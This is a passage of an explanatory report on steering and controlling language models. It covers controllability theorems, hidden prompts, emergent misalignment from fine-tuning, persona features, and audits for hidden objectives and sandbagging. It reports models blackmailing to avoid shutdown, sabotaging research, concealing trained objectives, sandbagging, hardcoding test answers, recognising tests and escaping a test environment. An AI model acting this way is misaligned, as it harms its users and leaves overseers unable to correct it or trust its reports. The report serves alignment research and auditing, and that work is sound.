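Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are out of reach, though only for a single attention layer. Such a layer adds up contributions from the fixed text and from the prompt. Suppose that the target points due east and that the fixed text alone pulls the output 3 units to the north. If each prompt token can pull it back by at most 1 unit, no prompt of two tokens can reach the target. The theorem no longer rules the target out for three tokens. In general, a target is unreachable if

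sideways error > kγ

where k is the number of prompt tokens and γ is a limit that one can calculate from the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the numbers representing a prompt token. A complete model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, which the theorem does not cover.

### Estimating what a model can reach

These experiments all concerned a single token. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured whole replies. They considered the assumptions behind earlier theory, including that of Soatto and colleagues, impractical. Their method treats the model as a black box and assumes only that the measured property has a limited range.

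The method divides this range into N bins. A score between 0 and 1, for example, gives ten bins of width 0.1. Starting from one text, the experimenter holds m conversations with randomly chosen requests and records which bins the replies fall into. By the first theorem, the sample will include every bin that has a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, if m is at least N and

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

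One conversation misses a bin of probability p with probability 1 − p, so all m conversations miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of N bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, which the formula keeps below δ. With ten bins and δ = p = 0.05, the formula gives log 0.005 / log 0.95 = 103.3, so the experimenter needs 104 conversations. The bound is then 10 × 0.95¹⁰⁴ ≈ 0.048, just under the limit of 0.05.

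Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on Gemma3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution and repeated the estimate 200 times. Samples of 104 replies met the theorem's 95% guarantee, and about 40 would have been enough.

The second theorem gives the number of starting texts. Nobody can try them all, so Cheng and colleagues count a bin as controllable if it is reachable from a share of at least 1 − α of them. They estimate the reachable set for k random starting texts and keep only the bins that appear in every one. A bin that is reachable from too few starting texts can survive by luck, but the probability of this is less than (1 − α)ᵏ. To keep the error from such bins below ε with confidence 1 − δ, the experimenter needs

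k ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − α)

With ε = δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this is log 0.0025 / log 0.9 = 56.9, so 57 starting texts are enough. At 104 conversations each, that makes 5,928 in total.

However, these numbers do not give 95% confidence in the final answer, because all 57 reachable sets have to be right. With 95% confidence in each set and in the choice of starting texts, the theorem guarantees the final answer with a probability of only 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. Setting δ to 0.0004 for each reachable set and 0.025 for the choice of starting texts brings the overall guarantee back to 95%, but requires 198 conversations from each of 64 starting texts, or 12,672 in all. Cheng and colleagues choose the two values automatically to minimize this total.

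### Asking for a given level of formality

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story with a requested formality score between 0 and 1. The starting texts were conversation openings written by another language model. A separate network scored the formality of each reply. If the score was off target, the model received an automatic message stating the requested score, the actual score, and whether its text was too formal or too informal. The conversation could last up to five turns.

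A model counted as fully controllable if it could reach every formality score to within 0.1 from at least 90% of starting texts. Without examples, none of the three models met this standard within five turns, and all of them tended to be too formal. In a second version, the opening request included five sample sentences, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to a very polite invitation to the terrace at 100%. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B then became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than repeated corrections did, while SmolLM3-3B benefited more from the corrections.

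Although each correction gave the model's exact error, replies often overshot the target instead of settling on it. In one conversation, the target was 25.65%, and Qwen3-4B adapted the sample sentence about being tired, which scored 12.27%. After one correction, it wrote a complaint about the rain that scored 25.24%. In another conversation, the target was 96.31%. Qwen3-4B scored above 99% every time, and its fifth reply was identical to its second.

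A model is fully controllable if some request leads to each result, even if that result isn't what the request asked for. A model that wrote formally when asked for informal text, and informally when asked for formal text, would pass this test. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the result matched the request. When given examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09. Two image generators produced every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested level and the actual one was below 0.1.

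Success at one task did not reliably predict success at another. When Cheng and colleagues asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B could be steered to 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B to only 7%. Qwen3-4B often fell back on stock sentences, such as the quick brown fox. Yet when they asked for an even or an odd number, Qwen3-4B was fully controllable and Gemma3-4B was not. A programmer can produce an even or odd number with a line of code that works every time, regardless of the preceding text, but nobody knows how to write a comparable line for a story that is 76% formal.

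### Larger models were easier to control

Cheng and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, without giving them examples. The share of the formality range that was controllable kept rising up to 14 billion. The match between request and result improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. Even the largest version missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by a third. Control over the number of characters and the average word length also improved with size. The paper gives the length of the conversations in these tests as five turns in one place and one turn in another.

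In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) found a related trend in Mamba, a type of language model whose internal state follows equations like those of the cart, except that the matrices change with the input. They calculated how strongly each token influences all later states and outputs, and found that this influence grew with model size and the amount of training data. This is weaker evidence about control, because a strong influence is of little use to someone who cannot predict its direction.

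Wiener wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. Among these models, ability and controllability increased together, because no prompt can get informal prose, for example, out of a model that cannot write it. This counts against the idea that every gain in ability reduces control.

The study by Cheng and colleagues does not settle whether people can control more capable systems. The tasks were harmless, and the researchers deliberately chose starting texts unrelated to formality. They cite work by Wolf and colleagues, who found that steering a model takes longer when the earlier text conflicts with the request. The models tested are also far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Those models would probably do much better at these tasks, but that would be little evidence about whether people can control them during a day of independent work.

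### Ruling an output out

A model is controllable if, for every output, some prompt produces it. If harmful text is among the possible outputs, a fully controllable model can't be guaranteed safe, because users can prompt it to produce that text. Soatto and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2023, warning that a skilled adversary could steer a controllable bot anywhere. Developers and adversaries both act on the model through its prompt, and the search method that Bhargava and colleagues used to measure control can also be used to attack the model.

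Soatto and colleagues propose that designers build safeguards into the step that picks each token, to steer the text away from a forbidden region before it enters, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles. This would give the designer a form of control that the user lacks, but it requires a reliable way to tell when an unfinished text is likely to become harmful.

Sampling can provide only limited reassurance that a model is safe. Cheng and colleagues suggest sorting outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe. By their first theorem, 72 conversations are enough to reveal, with 95% confidence, unsafe replies that occur at least one time in 20. Revealing those that occur one time in a million takes about 3.7 million conversations from each starting text.

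Even that result would hold only for requests drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. The prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found by searching token by token would rarely appear among ordinary requests, so a model could pass the sampling test and still fail against them. The verifiers for ACAS Xu avoid this problem because they cover every input in a range.

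### What the text reveals about the state

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models are observable, meaning that someone who sees only the text can work out the model's state. They proved that a plain language model is. For example, if the model can read only the last four tokens, each new token pushes out the oldest. After four steps, the observer has watched the model produce every token it is reading, and so knows its state. An observer who also knows the starting text knows the state from the beginning.

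The observer can determine the model's exact input without the weights, but needs them to calculate every activation. The proof also depends on the model receiving its own output as tokens. Liu and colleagues proved that if a model instead feeds lists of numbers back into itself, its state can be impossible to determine from its outputs.

Hidden prompts cause a more common problem. Companies often place a system prompt, a set of instructions that users do not see, before the user's text. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 different one-token hidden prompts and compared up to 100 tokens of the text that followed. The largest group of prompts that produced identical text made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and about 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. A user who sees only that text cannot tell which prompt in the group produced it, just as someone who has only the cart's speedometer cannot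 tell where the cart started.

Unlike the cart's starting position, a hidden prompt may become noticeable later. Liu and colleagues built one for LLaMA-2-7B from arbitrary numbers instead of a real token. When a user asked whether language models are dangerous, the model began with the same harmless explanation it gave without the hidden prompt, then directed the user to a website. A user who checked only the beginning of the answer would have had no warning. Finding such prompts took less than ten minutes on ordinary graphics cards.

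Users can improve their chances of telling hidden prompts apart by choosing their questions well. Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt so that different hidden prompts would lead to different replies. In a test with 1,000 hidden prompts on GPT-2, this reduced the largest group of indistinguishable prompts to about 1% of the total. The hidden prompts were made of real tokens, but the optimised user prompt consisted of arbitrary numbers that no user could type.

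### Recovering the input from activations

People who can see the activations are in a much better position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost never lead to the same activations at the last token. "Almost never" here means that exceptional models exist, but a model that starts from random weights has zero probability of becoming one.

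A model with a single weight w shows why. Suppose one prompt leads to the activation w² and another to w + 2. The two are equal only if w is exactly 2 or −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either. A real transformer's activations also depend smoothly on its weights, so the activations for any two prompts are equal either for all weights or only on an infinitely thin set of them. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that training steps can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto the thin set.

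The proof assumes smooth functions inside the network, which excludes the ReLU, and exact real numbers, which computers do not use. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for coincidences in existing models. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a coincidence was 0.000001. Rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits did not produce any either. Someone could still build an exception by hand, such as by giving two tokens identical starting numbers.

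The same paper introduces a method for recovering a prompt from recorded activations. A program tries tokens in the first position until the activations it calculates match the recorded ones, then does the same for each later position. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. The program needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. The activations at the last position contain enough information in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for using them alone to future work. They argue that a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text, and should protect the activations as it would the text.

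*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer is not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because several of its operations turn different inputs into the same output. A search that allows any list of numbers as input can find one that gives nearly the right output but does not resemble the original. Recovering the original input works only because the candidates are limited to real sequences of tokens. The theorem covers only such sequences, so this objection narrows its meaning without contradicting it.

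Liu and colleagues found different hidden prompts that produce the same text, while Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts produce different activations. Both can be true because the text includes only the token chosen at each step, not the rest of the calculation. An auditor with the weights and activations could therefore recover a hidden prompt that a user cannot infer. Recovering the prompt would not show how the model uses it.

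## Fine-tuning that changes more than was intended

A prompt steers a language model for one conversation. To change how the model behaves in every conversation, developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. These examples cover only a tiny share of the situations the model will encounter, and many different rules fit any set of examples, so it is hard to predict what the model will do in other situations.

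### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a company trains a filter to block fraudulent emails. In its training data, every fraudulent email has a suspicious link and a spelling mistake, and every genuine email has neither. The rules "block emails with suspicious links" and "block emails with spelling mistakes" both fit all the examples, but they give different results for a fraudulent email that has a suspicious link and no spelling mistakes.

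To see how training chooses between them, let x₁ be 1 if an email has a suspicious link and x₂ be 1 if it has a spelling mistake, and let both be 0 otherwise. The filter calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and blocks the email if the score is above 0.5. The target is 1 for fraudulent emails and 0 for genuine ones, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, each training step changes both weights by the same amount.

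If the filter had already learned something about spelling, it might start with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.8. Training then splits the missing 0.2 equally between the weights, which end at 0.1 and 0.9. The well-spelled fraudulent email scores 0.1 and gets through. If the weights start at 0.8 and 0 instead, the same training gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the filter blocks that email.

The size of the inputs also affects the weights. Suppose the filter counts spelling mistakes and each fraudulent email in the training data has three. If the weights start at zero, they end at 0.1 for the link and 0.3 for each mistake, so the mistakes contribute 90% of the total score. Training gives the most influence to whichever input reduces the error fastest, even though nobody at the company decided that spelling should count for more than links.

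The company could fix this by adding well-spelled fraudulent emails to the data, but only if someone thought to do so. Developers who fine-tune a language model have a harder job because the model's billions of weights already encode what it learned from an enormous amount of text, and nobody can list all the rules that would fit the new examples.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case that they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests.

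It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. It advised someone who had had enough of their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and in answer to another question it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means harmful behaviour that the developers did not intend. On a set of eight questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. (GPT-4o itself graded the answers, and the researchers left out incoherent ones.)

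Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not show this effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code with the requests changed so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These changed examples fit a harmless rule, "Write insecure code when someone asks for it." The original examples don't fit that rule, and they look like the work of an assistant that secretly harms its users. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content.

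The fine-tuning had not simply removed GPT-4o's safety training. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment also appeared in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had never been trained as an assistant.

The effect varied greatly between models. Weaker models showed almost none, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues also cite experiments in which the rate of misaligned answers rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, though not in Gemma. Larger models followed requests better in the formality experiments, but here more capable models generalized more broadly from the same narrow data, so greater ability does not by itself make fine-tuning more precise.

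The effect also depended on the format of the question. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, the misalignment rate rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences that favoured numbers such as 666. A model instructed to be evil had written the sequences, but they removed its instructions from the training data. The fine-tuned model was most misaligned when questions had the same format as the number problems. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when given a particular trigger, such as a chosen word in the user's message, so a developer who tested such a model with questions that lacked the trigger would find nothing wrong.

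### A feature for villains

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. A model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its ideas for making money quickly. Subtle mistakes in the training data led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

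When Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned in several of the subjects they tried. Because rewards convey so little information, as Turing had noted, the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features as a crosscoder does, but for a single layer. Theirs had 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at once. They picked 1,000 candidates from the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They then added each candidate to the original model's activations as it wrote, a technique known as steering, and checked whether its answers became misaligned. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and found that subtracting these from the misaligned models' activations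 made those models behave better.

The most powerful of the ten features was most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others were connected with sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a villain character reduces the training error because it makes the model more likely to write insecure code or bad advice, but it also makes the model more likely to write anything else a villain might. The villain character corresponds to the spelling weight that started at 0.8 in the email filter.

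Later work supports this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so it cannot be just a by-product of that fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with single features. Well-behaved models then gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and misaligned models returned almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

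The explanation is still incomplete. Models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehave in different ways. For instance, those trained on bad code wrote more about gaining control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Wang and colleagues found that steering with any single feature did not reproduce any of these models' patterns of misbehavior.

Removing the misalignment took little training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and that 0.1% came from one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

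But the correction was also imprecise. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had mostly removed the side effect and left more of the insecure coding. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level when training ended. Wang and colleagues warn that other forms of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

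### Training on reasons

Training meant to improve behaviour often has the opposite problem and changes too little. In fictional tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on behaving like the AIs in the science fiction in its training data. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

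The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands in which the AI could do something unethical to achieve its goal. They first trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI refrained, but this helped surprisingly little. Training on responses that also discussed the values at stake worked much better. The researchers obtained these by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception, and deleting the instructions before training.

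The researchers then tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
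| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice was therefore about 28 times as efficient as the dilemmas that resembled the tests. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. With advice in the same format but without that rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

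The models differed more in situations unlike the three tests. In a broader automated audit, training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Released models showed the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Training on similar dilemmas had made the tests less useful as a warning without removing most of the misbehaviour.

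Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of these concerned blackmail, yet training on them cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning (training with rewards). In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The model did not need the tools, but its behaviour in the three tests improved faster.

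As in emergent misalignment, examples of how a character behaves in one kind of situation changed the model's behaviour in very different ones. The context of the examples also mattered. The researchers report that training on good responses worked better if an instruction to be ruthless came before them. Similarly, insecure code had been harmless to train on when it followed a request for insecure code. The successful training therefore had broad effects, and it was useful because the developers wanted all of them.

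Kutasov and colleagues found the method largely by trying many datasets and measuring the results. They do not fully understand why, for example, a model learns the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content. They ran their experiments mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They do not expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

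In December 2026, seven months after these results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data could still succeed, since one well-tested dataset can generalise even if most do not. Lindsey also wrote that Claude and other systems had since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every Claude model it released after Opus 4.5, so the methods had evidently not solved the problem in general.

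AI systems can now do some of the trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and largely preserved the model's abilities. They also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents needed a test for each fault before they could start, so the approach does not directly help with side effects that nobody has thought to measure. Anthropic adds that the team did not check whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

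### Comparison with editing a program

A small change to a program can also affect distant parts of it. If a programmer changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars, another part of the program may produce an invoice that is a hundred times too high. Knight Capital's old code became dangerous partly because someone had moved a feature it relied on.

In a program, though, people can usually trace such effects. The programmer can search for every place that uses the function and check each one before making the change. If something breaks anyway, they can trace the wrong invoice back to the edited line. They can also undo that one edit and keep the later ones. The search may miss some connections, such as a separate program that reads the same file, but each connection depends on instructions that someone can find and read.

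A developer who compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning gets a very long list of slightly different numbers. The list doesn't show which behaviours each change affects. Restoring the old weights completely undoes the unintended changes, but also removes everything useful the model learned in the same training.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of features is the closest thing to a programmer's search. When they repeated the first step using only the training data, without the questions that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most. A developer who read through those 100 might have become suspicious before seeing any harmful answers. However, the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, and the two models they compared were separated only by a short, narrow course of training. After months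 of varied training, many more features would presumably have changed, most of them for good reasons.

Developers could also build models with internal boundaries. Anthropic has studied a training method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules. People can switch these modules on or off, much as a programmer can remove a component. It is less clear how to confine a character trait, which may affect every answer the model gives.

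### Evidence that training is precise

A good score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that nothing else has changed. Wang and colleagues trained one model to cheat on programming problems, and it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. When they mixed bad examples into good data, the toxic persona became more active with as little as 5% bad data, but the misalignment test didn't give a positive result until 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

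Successful forecasts would be much stronger evidence. Before training, developers would state which behaviours a dataset will change, by how much, and which it will leave alone. People who had not seen the data would then look for other changes, using unfamiliar situations and formats as well as the usual questions. The forecasts would have to hold for many datasets and models, and after further training, and some would have to be about results that most experts would have got wrong. Betley and colleagues note that emergent misalignment surprised even researchers in the field, so forecasting it would have been a good test.

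The testers would also need to look at real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model into every possible situation, and says that how well results carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This difference was reassuring, but the researchers would have guessed the opposite.

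Engineers could in principle prove that retraining a network as small as those in ACAS Xu had left its advice unchanged outside a chosen region of inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs for such a check. Its developers also can't say exactly where the region should end, because they usually want the new behaviour to extend to situations they have not thought of.

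## Audits of a model trained to have a hidden objective

Developers who test a fine-tuned model find only the side effects they think of testing for. An audit is a broader investigation of what a finished model has learned to do or aim at. It is hard to know how much an audit misses, because nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary model has learned. Researchers therefore train a model to have a secret objective and ask people who don't know the secret to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this kind of "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and four teams played it.

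### The objective and its concealment

Chatbot developers usually collect people's ratings of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But reward models make mistakes. If one overrates answers with precise numbers, for instance, a chatbot can raise its score by writing that July has 31.0 days, even though the decimal doesn't make the answer more useful.

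Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit mistakes like this one. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly simpler version of the training, carried out on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. In the first of three stages, the model learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or reminders to vote. The second stage trained it to favour answers that exploited all but five of these biases. Afterwards, the model exploited those five more often too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific habits.

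The third stage trained the model to hide its objective. Claude tried to get the model to reveal it in conversation, and the training favoured replies that revealed nothing. One of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect behaviour, so hiding the objective was also a way of pursuing it. After this stage, the replica almost never admitted to the objective, even when the questioner already knew about it.

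### Ways of finding it

Auditors can look for a hidden objective in a model's behaviour, training data or activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited a model trained to have such an objective found it.

Direct questions work badly on a model that has learned to hide its objective, so Marks and colleagues also used indirect ones. A chat model can also write the user's side of a conversation. If the auditor ends the text with a marker that opens the user's turn, the model makes up a user message, and its training in concealment may not cover that role. Before the replica had learned concealment, it wrote a message from a user asking why its answers contained unnecessary decimal places. In another method, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, and the model completes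 the sentence about the cause.

In the original game, the first method revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. With the second method, an auditor who draws 20 samples has a 91% chance of getting at least one revealing text, since 1 − 0.886²⁰ ≈ 0.91. With the first, the auditor needs about 250 samples for a 95% chance. The auditor also has to notice the revealing text among the others. Both methods failed almost completely on the finished replica, so their success depends on exactly how a model learned to conceal its objective.

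Searching the training data can be more direct. A semantic search finds passages that are close in meaning to a query, even if they share no words with it. An auditor who has noticed the odd decimal places could search for texts about them and find the invented documents. Outsiders usually can't do this, because few developers publish their training data.

The third approach uses sparse autoencoders, which Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the replica's answers. One of them was also active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending a film. Training had apparently linked these habits to the information about reward models. However, in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to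 chemistry and technology. The researchers also knew the hidden objective when they chose the feature, and they don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the hidden objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Data search and interpretability were both key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

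*AuditBench* offers a much larger sample, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. In each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other to conceal the behaviour.

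An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing plain text from prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
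| Chat, and writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, plain-text continuation was no better than chat alone, and the agent never tried continuation in two thirds of the runs. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false admissions.

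Success also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

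Tools that read activations helped mainly with the easiest models. The agent detected one such model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the test cases' answers into its code. The autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

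### False alarms

Marks and colleagues' game used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not be used to measure how often auditors would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models in a game led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did as well as they could, but the team was free to give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

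The auditors had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They classified only one correctly, because they caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models. In a second phase, they could train the models further. Training on a single correct worked answer from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But removing sandbagging was easier than identifying which models had it, because the training sometimes improved harmless models too. The auditors still misclassified three of the five models.

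Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher then spent up to two hours on the results and classified all five models correctly.

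The agent's own reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but these did not stand out in the average scores because even the harmless versions often behaved erratically. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues note that a model trained to hide its sabotage, or one that recognised the audit, would be harder to catch.

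### From planted aims to unplanned ones

All these success rates come from behaviour that researchers planted, so it is uncertain how well they apply to aims that arise by accident in training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviour help as much with behaviour that arises naturally.

Tests on planted behaviour could overstate or understate how easily auditors would find behaviour that arose on its own. *AuditBench* acknowledges that planted behaviour may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations. But Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, without having to reason about it. A model that had to plan its deception in writing might be easier to catch.

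*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) comes closer to a test on unplanned behaviour. OpenAI's agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automated auditor tried to get GLM 5.2, an unrelated model, to repeat the behaviour from four steps of that incident. Some steps took far more attempts than others. The auditor had a general description of each behaviour. An auditor of a new model would first have to think of the behaviour, and *AuditBench* identifies coming up with the right hypothesis as the hard part.

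### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural evidence is also weaker if a model can recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, auditors will see it misbehave in 1% of them, a tenth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would only measure that 1% more precisely.

Anthropic's models have often recognised tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that in September 2025 the model remarked on being tested, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the features connected with this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognition therefore seemed to explain some, but not all, of its improvement.

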